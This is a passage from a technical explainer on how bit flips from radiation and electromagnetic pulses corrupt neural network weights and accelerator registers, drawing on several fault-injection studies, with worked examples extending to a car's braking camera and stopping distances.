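| 8-bit integer, scale 1/128 | top bit | −0.5 |
| | second bit | 0 |
| | lowest bit | 0.508 |
| 4-bit integer, scale 1/8 | top bit | −0.5 |
| | second bit | 0 |
| | lowest bit | 0.625 |

Changing the top exponent bit of a 32-bit floating-point weight from 0 to 1 adds 128 to the exponent, which multiplies the weight by 2¹²⁸. This bit is 0 in every weight smaller than 2 in magnitude, which includes nearly all the weights in a typical network. If the weight is between 1 and 2, its exponent bits are 01111111, so the flip sets them all to 1 and produces NaN instead.

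A single flip can move the 8-bit weight by at most 1.0. Even if several of its bits flip, as can happen when one particle upsets neighbouring memory cells, the weight stays between −1 and 0.992. In *A Radiation-Hardened, Fault-Aware Quantized Neural Network That Self-Heals*, Ma and Bloom (2026) assumed in their simulations that a third of strikes flip more than one bit.

### How many weights are vulnerable

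In *Terminal Brain Damage*, Hong, Frigo and colleagues (2019) measured how single bit flips affect complete networks. They flipped one bit at a time in 19 image classifiers that used 32-bit floating point. They counted a parameter (a weight or other trained number) as vulnerable if flipping at least one of its bits reduced the network's accuracy by more than a tenth of its original value. In small networks for handwritten digits they tested every bit, but in the largest networks they tested only the top exponent bit, on random samples of 20,000 parameters.

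Between 40 and 99 per cent of the parameters were vulnerable, and in most networks the share was close to half. In the five networks where the team compared the two directions, only flips from 0 to 1 did such damage. The share was usually close to half because the effect of a flip depends on the weight's sign. A huge positive weight usually gives a huge positive total, which passes on to the next layer, while a huge negative weight usually gives a negative total, which the function f turns into zero. The network where 99 per cent of the parameters were vulnerable used a version of f that lets negative totals through.

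A random flip is less likely to damage a network than the share of vulnerable parameters suggests. In the classifier VGG-16, 42 per cent of the sampled parameters had a vulnerable top exponent bit, but each parameter has 32 bits, so a random flip has about a 1.3 per cent chance of hitting a vulnerable one. Hong and colleagues treat this as a lower bound on the chance of damage because flips in other bits may also do harm. When they stored a small digit classifier's parameters as 8-bit integers, the vulnerable share fell from 49 per cent to zero.

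A NaN can do damage even where a large number would not. In the first section's example of a single unit, a wrong weight had no effect when its input was 0. But 0 times NaN is NaN, and so is any sum that contains it. Gutiérrez-Zaballa, Basterretxea and Echanobe (2024), in *Evaluating Single Event Upsets in Deep Neural Networks for Semantic Segmentation*, found this effect in a network that assigns every pixel of a road scene to one of six classes. They simulated 155,000 single flips. The most sensitive parameters were factors that each rescale a whole grid of activations. Many of these factors lie between 1 and 2. The network's deepest layers contributed almost nothing to the result, yet a NaN there still reached the output. A comparison such as "is NaN above 0.5?" is always false, so the braking camera's software would report no pedestrian unless it also checked for NaN.

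### One magnetic pulse on a memory chip

Hong's team and Gutiérrez-Zaballa's used software to choose which bits to flip. In *The Weight of a Bit*, Breier, Kučerák and Hou (2026) used electromagnetic fault injection (EMFI), in which a magnetic pulse from a small coil determines which bits flip. They targeted a 4-megabyte memory chip and first searched its surface for the place where a pulse corrupted the most data.

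They tested four image classifiers (ResNet-18, ResNet-34, ResNet-50 and VGG-11) in each of the four formats. Most of the networks were too large for the chip, so the team cut the weights into 4-megabyte segments. They wrote one segment to the chip, applied a single pulse, read the segment back and put it into an otherwise undamaged network. They then measured that network's accuracy on 4,096 pictures. This produced 352 damaged networks.

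The pulse changed a similar share of bits in every format, on average 6.0 per cent for 32-bit floating point, 6.1 for 16-bit, 7.5 for 8-bit integers and 6.2 for 4-bit integers. In a full segment, 6 per cent is about two million bits. The effect on accuracy differed greatly between formats. The table shows top-1 accuracy, the percentage of pictures for which the network gave its highest score to the right class. Random guessing among the 1,000 classes would give 0.1 per cent.

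| Network and format | Undamaged | Front of network hit | Middle hit | Back hit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-11, 32-bit floating point | 68.3 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.12 |
| VGG-11, 16-bit floating point | 68.3 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 62.8 |
| VGG-11, 8-bit integer | 68.2 | 0.15 | 68.1 | 54.1 |
| VGG-11, 4-bit integer | 68.2 | 0.07 | 65.0 | 20.2 |
| ResNet-50, 8-bit integer | 75.2 | 0.15 | 5.2 | 49.1 |
| ResNet-18, 8-bit integer | 68.8 | 0.07 | 0.7 | 6.4 |

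The floating-point networks' accuracy collapsed almost regardless of which segment was damaged. The one clear exception was damage to the last, partly filled segment of the 16-bit VGG-11. The abstract reports that the 8-bit VGG-11 kept about 70 per cent top-1 accuracy, practically its undamaged level, but this was true only when the pulse hit the middle of the network. When the front segment was damaged, every network in the table, including the 8-bit VGG-11, did no better than guessing.

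### Why similar damage had such different effects

The first reason is the exponent, where a flipped bit can turn a floating-point weight into NaN or a huge number. About 1.3 per cent of the 32-bit weights in a damaged segment became NaN, which is some 13,000 in a full segment of roughly a million weights. Any one of these can spread to everything calculated from it. Other weights grew to around 10³⁸. In the 16-bit networks only 0.1 per cent of weights became NaN, but the range of the weights still grew about a millionfold. The integer weights have no exponent, so flipped bits could not take them outside their range.

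The pulse also left many bytes (groups of eight bits) as 11111111 or 11111110. Four bytes of the second pattern make a 32-bit floating-point number of about −1.7 × 10³⁸. Breier and colleagues write that either byte gives an 8-bit weight its maximum value. In the signed format they describe, however, 11111111 is −1 and 11111110 is −2, so the pulse set these weights close to zero, which is about the mildest change it could have made. The 8-bit networks might have done worse on a chip whose damaged bytes tended towards 01111111, which is 127. Part of their advantage in this experiment may therefore come from this chip's particular pattern of errors.

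The middle of VGG-11 held up so well because a pulse there hit only a small part of one very large layer. That layer has about 103 million weights, or 98 megabytes in 8-bit form. A 4-megabyte segment covers 4 per cent of it, and a pulse corrupted roughly 15 per cent of the bytes in a segment, so it changed only about 0.6 per cent of the layer's weights. At the front of the network, one segment contains several complete layers, and all later layers depend on their output. The whole 8-bit ResNet-18 fits into three segments. A pulse that affects a fixed amount of memory therefore damages a much larger share of a small network, and the results do not show that a large network would survive losing the same share.

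Repeated pulses at the same position corrupted the same memory addresses, even after the team switched the chip off and on or returned on another day. Damage was dense in the first 2 megabytes and then dropped sharply, so a layer stored in the first half of a segment took more damage than one in the second half, whatever its role in the network. Breier and colleagues suspect that the drop comes from the way the memory handles bursts of data or from the limited reach of the probe. The 352 networks also share much of their damage pattern, so they are not independent samples of what interference can do. Tests with single random flips may represent such damage poorly.

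The set-up isolates the effect of the number format, but its conditions are very different from those in a car in traffic. The probe was close to the most sensitive spot of a bare memory chip without error correction. Inference ran afterwards on a separate, undisturbed graphics processor (GPU), so the results exclude faults during computation. All four networks were classifiers, which can tolerate some error in their scores as long as the correct class still scores highest. Ma and Bloom point out that networks which output a quantity depend more on the exact size of their internal values. A distance estimate could be wrong even if every weight stayed within its range.

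### The 32-bit numbers inside an 8-bit model

An "8-bit" network usually contains some wider numbers, such as the bias, the constant b in each unit's sum. The products of 8-bit numbers can add up to far more than 127, so the chip collects them in a 32-bit integer. The bias is also 32 bits wide so that the chip can add it directly. Biases take up little memory, but flipping a high bit of a 32-bit integer can change it by more than a billion steps.

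*Bit-Flip Attacks on Quantized Neural Networks without Knowledge of Model Parameters* (Abumandour, Ramichetty and colleagues, 2026) is mainly about deliberate attacks but also reports the effect of random flips. In an 8-bit ResNet-18, a single flip lowered accuracy by a median of 75 percentage points when it hit the parameters kept at high precision, compared with a median of zero when it hit the 8-bit parameters. The high-precision flip noticeably changed about half of the network's activations, and the 8-bit flip changed about 1 per cent.

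These sensitive numbers are rare. In the image networks the team tested, 8-bit parameters accounted for up to 99.8 per cent of all parameter bits. If the other 0.2 per cent are high-precision, a random flip has a 1 in 500 chance of hitting one of them. After 100 random flips, the chance of at least one such hit is about 18 per cent. So even if the median flip has no effect, a device that runs for a long time without reloading its weights may still face a substantial risk. Hong's team found no vulnerable parameters in their 8-bit digit classifier, perhaps because they converted every layer's parameters to 8 bits.

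In the segmentation study, quantisation helped little when a flip hit a bias in the last layer. That layer has six biases, one for each class. If a positive bias becomes enormous, the network assigns every pixel to that class, and if a negative bias becomes far more negative, the network assigns no pixels to that class. From the share of pixels in each class, Gutiérrez-Zaballa and colleagues calculated that a flip in the top exponent bit of one of these biases should change 37 per cent of the pixels on average, and they measured 34 per cent. In the quantised network, flips in most of the high bits of the integer biases changed about 38 per cent. Flips in that network's 8-bit weights had almost no effect except in the first layer.

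The scale and the zero point are also vulnerable to flips. *From Arithmetic to Logic* (Bacellar, Chemudupati and colleagues, 2026) shows mathematically that a flip in an integer adds an error of fixed size, while a flip in an exponent multiplies the number. The scale is often a floating-point number, so a flip in its exponent multiplies all the weights that share it. If the layer with 36,864 weights from the first section has one 32-bit scale and one 8-bit zero point, they occupy 40 of its 294,952 bits, and about one random flip in 7,400 would hit them. Breier's team damaged segments of the weight tables but apparently left the scales intact, so their experiment did not test this case.

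Storing weights as integers therefore makes a model safer against random flips in the weights, which make up nearly all of the stored bits. But it does not usefully limit the damage from a single flip that could occur anywhere in the model. A carmaker that wants to claim such a limit has to know where the biases and scales are stored and handle them separately.

The choice of scale also matters for ordinary weights. *Random and Adversarial Bit Error Robustness* (2021) compares several 8-bit schemes and finds that they differ clearly in how much random bit errors disturb the weights. Suppose one layer's weights lie between −0.1 and 0.1, but the whole network shares a scale that covers −1 to 1. A flip in the top bit then changes a weight by 1.0, ten times the largest weight in the layer. If the layer had its own scale, the same flip would change the weight by only 0.1.

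### Whether four bits are safer than eight

Bacellar and colleagues conclude that lower precision makes a network more resistant. In their formula for integer weights, each bit flips independently with a small probability p. The expected squared error in a unit's total is then approximately

p × (4ᴮ − 1)/3 × (x₁² + x₂² + … + xₙ²)

where B is the number of bits per weight and x₁ to xₙ are the inputs. The factor (4ᴮ − 1)/3 is 21,845 for 8 bits and only 85 for 4 bits, which looks like a large advantage for the shorter format.

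However, the formula measures error in integer steps, and a 4-bit step is larger. Multiplying the squared error by S² converts it to real units. With the scales in the table for the weight 0.5, this gives 21,845/128² = 1.33 for 8 bits and 85/8² = 1.33 for 4 bits. If both formats cover the same range and each bit is equally likely to flip, they have the same expected error. The team's experiments do support the broader ranking. Their small floating-point networks fell to chance level when about one bit in 100,000 flipped, while networks with 1-bit weights stayed usable up to about one in 1,000.

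In Breier's experiment, the 4-bit networks did worse than the 8-bit ones. A segment holds twice as many 4-bit weights, so a pulse reached a larger part of the network, and each corrupted byte could spoil two weights. How the software stores the weights also matters. In *SPINE*, Guimarães, Kersz and colleagues (2026) ran three satellite-picture classifiers with 840 to 3,744 weights on a microcontroller. They flipped random bits in one layer until at least one picture's class changed, then restored the weights and began again. Layers with two 4-bit weights in each byte failed after fewer flips than layers with only one, because flips in the unused half of a byte rarely caused a wrong class.

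The researchers conclude that packing the weights severely reduces reliability. But the unpacked version uses twice as much memory, so at a given upset rate it gets twice as many flips per hour. If flips in the unused half of each byte had no effect, the average time until the first wrong classification would be the same for both versions. Packing makes the device less reliable only if it reduces the number of flips the model can tolerate by more than half.

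In this experiment, the first layers were the most sensitive, as in Breier's networks. Most misclassifications came from flips in low-order bits, although these flips change a weight least. Flips in the sign bit of 8-bit weights more often crashed the program, which does not count as a silent error. Protecting only the top bits would therefore leave most of these silent errors in place.

### Pruned and small models

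Pruning removes the weights or whole groups of units that contribute least to the result. This leaves the network with less redundancy, so the remaining weights should be more sensitive to flipped bits. The segmentation study supports this: Gutiérrez-Zaballa and colleagues pruned 99 per cent of the parameters with almost no loss of accuracy, but the pruned network made more errors for a given number of flips, in both floating-point and integer formats. *Balancing Robustness and Efficiency in Embedded DNNs Through Activation Function Selection* (2025) also finds that pruning makes errors more harmful.

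The pruned network also has about a hundredth as many bits that can flip. The team injected up to 2,000 random flips into the 8-bit version of each network, which is about one bit in 125,000 for the full network and one in 1,300 for the pruned one. At the same upset rate per bit, the pruned network would receive 10 flips in the time the full one received 1,000. For radiation, a safety engineer needs to compare the networks at the same upset rate per bit, and either may prove more robust. The pruned network has no such advantage against a pulse that corrupts a fixed area of memory.

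Dangarikar and Merkel (2026), in *Understanding Fault Tolerance of Adversarially Robust Pruned Models*, found no significant increase in sensitivity to faults after pruning. They pruned a small digit classifier to different degrees, then simulated faults by setting some of the remaining weights to zero. With 40 per cent of the remaining weights zeroed, average accuracy was 70 per cent for the unpruned network, 94 per cent for the network with 40 per cent of its weights pruned, and 72 per cent for the one with 80 per cent pruned. The result is weak evidence about flipped bits because each average comes from only five runs, with a standard deviation of 31 points for the unpruned network, and because setting a weight to zero cannot produce the huge values or NaNs that a flipped bit can.

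Evidence on whether larger networks tolerate faults better is also mixed. Breier and colleagues cite an earlier experiment in which magnetic pulses reduced the accuracy of lightweight networks by up to 40 per cent, while larger ones did better. Bacellar and colleagues found the opposite with 32-bit digit classifiers. When one bit in 100,000 flipped, a network with 1,024 units in its middle layer lost nearly 40 per cent of its accuracy, while one with 64 units lost hardly any. They attribute this to errors adding up across a unit's many inputs.

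A simpler explanation for much of the difference may be that the wide network has more bits to flip. For digit images of 28 by 28 pixels, it has about 813,000 weights and the narrow network about 51,000. At that error rate, the wide network receives about 260 flips per trial and the narrow one 16. On average, the wide network has eight flips in top exponent bits per trial, while the narrow network has one every two trials. The wide network may be no more fragile per flip, but at a fixed error rate per bit it is much more likely to suffer one of the few flips that matter.

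## Masked, silent and lasting errors in a running model

Most of the tests on stored weights ran the damaged network on an otherwise undisturbed computer. In a car, a disturbance reaches the chip while it is running, so errors can also start as the chip moves pixels, adds up products or keeps track of the next step.

An error in a running model may disappear before it reaches the output (masking) or cause silent data corruption, a wrong result without a warning. The hardware or software may also detect and report the error (a detected error), for example when a memory check finds a damaged bit that it cannot repair. Finally, the device may hang and produce no result until something restarts it.

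Testers of conventional programs usually compare the output bit by bit with that of an undisturbed run. This is too strict for a classifier, which returns a list of scores, because a change in the fourth decimal place seldom matters. *Understanding Error Propagation in Deep Learning Neural Network (DNN) Accelerators and Applications* (Li, Hari and colleagues, 2017) therefore counts silent data corruption by four separate criteria: a change in the top class, a new top class from outside the original top five, a change of more than 10 per cent in the top score, and a change of more than 20 per cent in that score. The four counts were similar for networks with 1,000 classes, because a fault that changed the top class usually met the other criteria too, but they differed considerably for a network with ten classes.

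### One wrong activation on its way to the answer

Most image networks use a rectifier (ReLU) as the function f, which turns negative totals into zero. Max pooling often follows, and keeps only the largest activation in each small window.

Suppose a unit in a toy network has a correct total of −0.4, so the rectifier gives 0. The other three activations in its window are 0.3, 0.7 and 1.6, so pooling passes on 1.6. The last layer multiplies this value by 0.1 for the class "pedestrian" and by 0.5 for "lamp post", then adds contributions from other units. The final scores are 2.9 for "pedestrian" and 2.1 for "lamp post", so the network's answer is "pedestrian". The table shows what happens when a fault changes the unit's total.

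| Total | After rectifier | After pooling | Pedestrian | Lamp post | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| −0.4 (correct) | 0 | 1.6 | 2.90 | 2.10 | pedestrian |
| −3.0 | 0 | 1.6 | 2.90 | 2.10 | masked by the rectifier |
| 0.9 | 0.9 | 1.6 | 2.90 | 2.10 | masked by pooling |
| 3.0 | 3.0 | 3.0 | 3.04 | 2.80 | wrong scores, same class |
| 5.0 | 5.0 | 5.0 | 3.24 | 3.80 | wrong class |

If class a is winning with score sₐ and class b is second with s_b, an increase Δ in the pooled value changes the answer when

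Δ × (w_b − wₐ) > sₐ − s_b

where wₐ and w_b are the last layer's weights for the two classes. Here that means 0.4Δ > 0.8, so the pooled value has to rise by more than 2. If the scores had been 2.9 and 2.7, a rise of just over 0.5 would have been enough. A network that is unsure of its answer therefore leaves less room for error.

False high values are more dangerous than false low ones. If a fault erased the 1.6, pooling would pass on 0.7 instead, a loss of only 0.9, but a false high value can be as large as the number format allows. The fourth row of the table also shows that masking depends on which output the car uses. Software that reads only the winning class gets the same answer as before, but the braking camera compares a score with a threshold, and a shifted score could fall on the wrong side of it.

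### How one register can spoil a whole layer

Many accelerators do their arithmetic in a systolic array, a grid of cells that each multiply two numbers and add the product to a running sum. In the common design that keeps weights in place, each cell holds one weight. Activations enter at the left and move one cell right each clock cycle, while the running sums move down. Each column produces the total for one unit of the network.

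In an example grid of two rows and two columns, the first column holds the weights 4 and 1, the second holds −1 and 5, and the inputs are 3 and 2. The first column gives 3 × 4 + 2 × 1 = 14, and the second gives 3 × (−1) + 2 × 5 = 7. The damage from one flipped bit depends on which register (a small store for one number) it occurs in.

| Register with the flipped bit | Example | Wrong results |
|---|---|---|
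| Running sum in column 1 | 12 becomes 44 | one value: 46 instead of 14 |
| Activation entering row 1 | 3 becomes 7 | both columns for this input: 30 and 3 |
| Weight in column 1 | 4 becomes 12 | column 1 for every input until the grid loads new weights |
| Setting for the whole layer, such as its size or scale | wrong scale | potentially every value in the layer |

In a convolution, one column can produce an entire output grid, so a single wrong weight can affect the result at thousands of image positions. An activation corrupted halfway along its row affects only the columns it has not yet reached.

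The same number may also sit in a buffer, a small memory beside the grid, from which the cells read it several times. In an example from *API-Based Hardware Fault Simulation for DNN Accelerators* (Omland, Peng and colleagues, 2022), four arrays multiply two 16-by-16 matrices and build the result from 16 blocks. A bit flip in a buffer corrupts two blocks if it occurs before the first use, one if it occurs between uses, and none if it occurs after the last.

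Faults in control circuits spread further. *Revealing GPUs Vulnerabilities by Combining Register-Transfer and Software-Level Fault Injection* simulated a graphics processor, register by register, while it multiplied 8-by-8 blocks of numbers. The processor's scheduler distributes work among the parallel units. When a fault there corrupted the result, all or nearly all of the numbers were wrong in about 55 per cent of cases. Faults in the registers between processing stages more often spoiled a single row.

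### Which registers matter most

Jonckers, Vinck and colleagues (2025), in *Analysis of Single Event Induced Bit Faults in a Deep Neural Network*, applied this kind of register-level simulation to an 8-bit systolic array. For each image, they ran the network once without a fault, then repeatedly, each time flipping one bit in a random register at a random moment. They tested a simple three-layer network and the convolutional network LeNet on handwritten digits, and a second version of LeNet on small colour photographs.

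Flips in the 8-bit registers hardly ever changed the predicted class. The most sensitive registers were the 32-bit accumulators at the bottom of the columns, which add up partial sums when a layer has more inputs than the grid has rows. A flip there changed the predicted class in up to about 25 per cent of runs for the three-layer network, 2.5 per cent for LeNet on digits and 30 per cent for LeNet on photographs.

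A flipped bit in an accumulator can change the output far more than one in an activation. Suppose an accumulator should hold 1,000. The chip divides this by 32, rounds it and limits it to the range of an 8-bit integer, which gives 31. Flipping the bit worth 4 produces 1,004, which still gives 31. Flipping the bit worth 4,096 produces 5,096, or 159 after division and rounding, which the chip limits to 127. Of the 32 possible flips, only four leave the output unchanged. Nineteen raise it to 127, and flipping the sign bit gives −128, which the rectifier turns into 0. By comparison, a flipped bit in an 8-bit activation changes its value by at most 128. With a weight of 5, that would add 640 to the sum and 20 to the output. Accumulators also hold their values for longer, so a particle has more time to hit them before the chip has used the number.

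Jonckers and colleagues attribute the large difference between the two LeNets to training. The digit network classified 98.6 per cent of its pictures correctly and the photograph network 70.8 per cent, so the photograph network probably had smaller margins between its scores. That fits the formula above, but the networks also differed in their pictures and number of input channels, so the experiment did not isolate the effect of accuracy. It also counted every change of class, even from a wrong answer to the right one.

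Bit flips in the grid's own 32-bit registers did less harm as the grid grew. But a larger grid has more of these registers that can be hit. A 16-by-16 grid has 64 times as many cells as a 2-by-2 grid, so it may still produce as many wrong answers per hour, or more, despite the lower risk per flip.

In the 2017 study by Li and colleagues, rectifiers and pooling in the classifier AlexNet masked about 84 per cent of the injected faults before the last layer, and only about 5.5 per cent of the rest changed the winning class. A bit flip in the largest buffer changed the answer of a small network called ConvNet in 70 per cent of cases, compared with 0.16 per cent or less for three deeper networks. The study's estimates for all buffers add up to about 157 wrong results per billion hours for ConvNet and 3 for AlexNet on the same simulated chip.

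The team concluded that deeper networks are more immune, but the number format could also explain the result. The chip used 16-bit numbers with a range of about −32 to 32. ConvNet's first-layer activations stay between −1.5 and 1.4, so a flipped bit worth 16 can produce a value more than ten times larger than any normal one. AlexNet's first-layer activations reach several hundred, and the format cuts them off at 32, so a flip there cannot create a value larger than those already present. ConvNet also has 10 output classes, while AlexNet has 1,000, so the experiment cannot separate the effect of depth from these other differences.

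### A magnetic pulse on a working accelerator

Simulations leave out anything that was not modeled, such as the software that controls a commercial chip. In *Characterizing the Fault Response of the Intel Neural Compute Stick 2*, Kučerák, Breier and Hou (2026) tested a complete device, a USB stick containing a chip that runs neural networks for cameras. They applied electromagnetic fault injection to the accelerator itself, whereas in the experiment described earlier they had damaged weights in a separate memory chip.

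They used three image classifiers, ResNet-18, ResNet-50 and VGG-11, with normal accuracies of 72, 78 and 71 per cent on the test pictures. For each trial they loaded the network, checked it on a reference picture and had the stick classify 512 images. They applied a single pulse, either during this work or shortly before it, when the stick was idle with the network already loaded. Then they reloaded the network for the next trial. They ran 256 trials for each network and timing, 1,536 in all, and sorted the outcomes into four classes:

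- **Unchanged:** accuracy stayed within 1 percentage point of normal.
- **Minor change:** accuracy differed by between 1 and 50 points.
- **Lasting collapse:** accuracy fell by more than 50 points and stayed low until the network was loaded again.
- **Device failure:** the stick hung, disconnected or reported an error, and needed its power switched off and on.

| Outcome | ResNet-18, pulse during | ResNet-18, pulse before | ResNet-50, pulse during | ResNet-50, pulse before | VGG-11, pulse during | VGG-11, pulse before |
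|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 146 | 175 | 122 | 138 | 64 | 91 |
| Minor change | 1 | 0 | 7 | 0 | 41 | 60 |
| Lasting collapse | 61 | 47 | 79 | 68 | 48 | 75 |
| Device failure | 48 | 34 | 48 | 50 | 103 | 30 |

Depending on the network and timing, between 18 and 31 per cent of trials ended in a lasting collapse. Kučerák and colleagues report accuracies below 5 per cent after these collapses. The stick kept returning answers as normal and reported no error, so a timer that only detects a stopped device would have missed all 378 collapses.

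The stick failed in two ways across the 22 ResNet-50 collapses for which the team recorded full outputs. In 12 of them, many scores were at the limits of the number format and every picture received the same class. In the other 10, the scores looked normal but were mostly wrong, and the most common class accounted for about 8 per cent of answers instead of 0.4 per cent. These milder cases agreed with the undamaged network on about 23 per cent of pictures. That is hard to reconcile with the 2 to 3 per cent accuracy the paper gives for collapsed ResNet-50 runs, so some collapses may have been less complete than the paper's figure implies.

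A trial classed as "unchanged" could still include a few new mistakes, because a change of 1 percentage point corresponds to about five of the 512 pictures. The 736 unchanged trials, 48 per cent of the total, are therefore an upper limit on how often the pulse had no effect.

### Why the damage lasted, and why the networks differed

The chip keeps some data from one picture to the next, and damage to these data can outlast the pulse. Kučerák and colleagues name three kinds of data that may have been damaged: the weights, the program instructions loaded with them, and settings such as scales and memory addresses. Reloading the network restored normal accuracy after every collapse. The team could not read the chip's memory, so they do not know which of the three was damaged.

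Across the three networks, 188 trials collapsed when the pulse hit the stick during a calculation and 190 when it hit beforehand, while the stick was idle. A pulse on an idle stick cannot disturb a calculation in progress, so the similar counts support the explanation that the pulse changed stored data. A check made only when the network is loaded would miss this damage.

Minor changes are more varied. In some trials, the model kept mislabeling a few pictures, which suggests a small error in stored data. In others, it mislabeled a picture once and labeled it correctly on the next attempt, so the error had probably affected only an activation.

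VGG-11 had 101 minor changes in 512 trials, compared with 8 in 1,024 for the two ResNets combined. The researchers hypothesize that VGG-11's very large final layers can absorb a local error, so that the model still classifies some pictures correctly. They also hypothesize that it failed frequently during inference because its greater size forces the chip to move more data, which gives the pulse more chances to disrupt control circuits.

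Kučerák and colleagues also conclude that the choice of network can make a device more reliable. The counts support this only in part. VGG-11 had the fewest collapses when the pulse came during inference and the most when it came before. The low count is partly due to its many device failures, because a stick that has hung cannot give wrong answers. Among trials that finished with the pulse during inference, VGG-11 collapsed in 31 per cent and ResNet-18 in 29 per cent. The ResNets differed more consistently, with ResNet-50 collapsing more often at both timings (147 collapses in 512 trials, against 108 for ResNet-18).

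These percentages do not measure how often such a stick would fail in use. The team removed the casing of a consumer device, held the coil very close to the chip and chose a spot where earlier pulses had often changed the accuracy but seldom stopped the device. That choice partly explains the balance between silent errors and hangs. When the researchers pulsed an idle stick at 2,750 random points, only three trials (about 0.1 per cent) produced a clear collapse. They tested only one stick and did not run an equally long series without pulses. A repeat on another day, at a different spot, gave almost identical counts, so a random malfunction of the set-up is unlikely to be the main cause.

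### Are neural networks naturally fault tolerant?

Engineers have long expected neural networks to cope well with faults because they spread their work over many similar units, as brains do. *Fault Tolerance in Distributed Neural Computing* (2015) cites an early proposal that the less critical parts of such a system need not be especially reliable. It also cites the objection that a network may use all of its many units fully, leaving no spares. The paper describes the findings as sometimes contradictory when explaining its own experiments.

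Experiments have confirmed several mechanisms that help neural networks tolerate faults. A unit adds up many products, so a small error in one of them barely changes the total. Rectifiers, pooling and rounding remove many errors completely, and those that remain affect a classifier's decision only if they change the order of the scores. In *Understanding Error Propagation in Deep-Learning Neural Networks Accelerators and Applications*, a retrospective of their earlier work, Li, Hari and colleagues (2025) collected results for about a dozen image networks. They report that roughly 0.1 to 1.6 per cent of injected faults changed the output, and they call such networks "naturally highly resilient".

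Omland and colleagues, most of whom work at Intel, say that accelerator designers already count on neural networks being robust so that they can use less hardware protection and gain speed. Their evidence that networks are more robust than other programs is a footnote comparing error thresholds from one paper with requirements from another.

*Revealing GPUs Vulnerabilities by Combining Register-Transfer and Software-Level Fault Injection* compares six conventional programs with two neural networks on the same graphics processor. The researchers corrupted the result of one instruction per run, using error sizes taken from their register-level simulation, and counted how often the program's final output differed at all.

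| Program | Runs with a changed output (%) |
|---|---|
| Gaussian elimination | 100 |
| Matrix multiplication | 99 |
| LU decomposition (linear algebra) | 99 |
| Quicksort (sorting) | 95 |
| Lava (particle simulation) | 91 |
| Hotspot (physics simulation) | 37 |
| YOLOv3 (object detection) | 27 |
| LeNet (digit recognition) | 4 |

This is good evidence that networks mask more errors than many other programs. But Hotspot is fairly close to YOLOv3, so conventional programs can also mask most errors. And a matrix multiplication has almost no later steps that could remove an error, whereas a network follows its many multiplications with rectifiers and further layers.

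The table's results also assume that an instruction has already gone wrong, so they don't reflect how often this happens. A program that keeps more of the chip busy gives particles more to hit. *Demystifying GPU Reliability* compared simulations with neutron-beam tests equivalent to more than 13 million years of natural exposure on the ground. Networks and matrix multiplication both make heavy use of the arithmetic units most sensitive to neutrons, though the networks' strong masking offsets part of this sensitivity. Masking did not help against crashes and hangs, most of which started outside the arithmetic. On average, the beam caused at least 60 times as many crashes and hangs as the researchers had predicted from faults in arithmetic and memory.

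The effect also depends on the kind of fault. In the eight-program comparison, flipping single bits in LeNet's calculations did not change the class of any digit. When a block of results was corrupted instead, in the patterns caused by scheduler and pipeline faults, 20 per cent of the resulting errors changed the classification completely, and for YOLOv3 the figure was 15 per cent. In *Characterizing a Neutron-Induced Fault Model for Deep Neural Networks* (2022), which used real neutrons, up to 61 per cent of the errors in the networks' output were critical, meaning that they affected detection. This is a share of only the errors that reached the output, so it does not contradict the low percentages for injected faults, but it does show that errors that escape masking are often serious.

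Tolerance also depends on the hardware running the model. Brown (2026), in *The Reliability of YOLO Object Detection on the AMD Versal*, injected faults into the programmable part of a chip running an object detector. Up to 9 per cent of the faults caused a hang or a silent error, depending on model size and accelerator configuration. Li's retrospective itself says that the old belief in built-in tolerance does not always hold, because a single transient fault can cause a safety violation.

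An average error rate also doesn't show how the errors are distributed. If 1 per cent of all answers are wrong after a fault in stored data, each fault might affect one frame in a hundred, which at 30 frames a second would mean about 18 wrong frames a minute, scattered among good ones. Or 99 faults in 100 might have no effect while the last one makes every frame wrong until the computer reloads the network. The braking camera checks several frames in a row, so it might tolerate scattered errors but not continuous ones. On the Neural Compute Stick, the results for the two ResNets were much closer to the second pattern, with 581 trials unchanged, 8 minor changes and 255 collapses.

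## When a wrong output becomes a dangerous failure

The experiments on the Neural Compute Stick measured how often a model's outputs were wrong. Whether a wrong output can hurt anyone depends on what the rest of the machine does with it.

People use "model failure" for four different events: a number inside the model changes, the output changes, accuracy on a test set falls, or the system has a dangerous failure, meaning one that can lead the whole machine to cause harm. Each of the first three can happen without the next. Masking often stops a changed number from affecting the output. If a pedestrian's detection score drops from 0.93 to 0.88 and the threshold is 0.5, the output has changed but the car brakes as before. The link between test accuracy and dangerous failures is even weaker.

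### A van, a lost frame and two lost seconds

Suppose the braking camera labels a van as a lorry but puts the box in the right place and gets the distance right. The car still brakes as it should. A test that scores each class separately would count an error, but the one Liao and colleagues used on striped pictures would not, because it puts all vehicles in one class. The wrong label could still affect a planner that predicts lorries will pull away slowly.

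Now suppose the camera misses a pedestrian standing in the lane. The car is travelling at 15 metres per second (54 km/h), so at 30 frames a second it covers 0.5 metres per frame. Its stopping distance is

d_stop = vt + v²/(2a)

where v is the speed, t the delay before the brakes act, and a the deceleration. With a delay of 0.2 seconds and hard braking at 7.5 m/s² on a dry road, the stopping distance is 3 + 15 = 18 metres. One lost frame costs 0.5 metres and two lost seconds cost 30 metres. The table assumes that the car otherwise brakes as soon as the pedestrian comes into view.

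| Pedestrian comes into view at | No error | One frame lost | Two seconds lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 m | stops 42 m short | stops 41.5 m short | stops 12 m short |
| 40 m | stops 22 m short | stops 21.5 m short | hits at 11 m/s |
| 18.2 m | stops 0.2 m short | hits at 2 m/s | hits at 15 m/s |

In the 40-metre case, the car has 10 metres left after two lost seconds. It covers 3 metres before the brakes act and brakes over the remaining 7, which leaves a speed of √(15² − 2 × 7.5 × 7), or about 11 m/s.

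If the pedestrian comes into view at distance d, the longest harmless gap is (d − d_stop)/v. At 40 metres this is 22/15, or about 1.5 seconds, so the camera could miss 44 frames in a row without a collision.

Missing a pedestrian for two seconds is a dangerous failure even if the pedestrian is 60 metres away, because the pedestrian could have been closer. A single missed frame can matter too, but only if the pedestrian appears where the car can barely stop in time. A carmaker therefore has to decide how long an error may last, and an accuracy score does not help it decide.

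### How the rest of the car absorbs or amplifies an error

A real car has more software between the detector and the brakes than this example does. A tracker links detections from one frame to the next and predicts where each object should appear. If the detector misses a known pedestrian for a few frames, the tracker can continue to estimate the pedestrian's position, but it cannot do this for someone the detector has not yet found.

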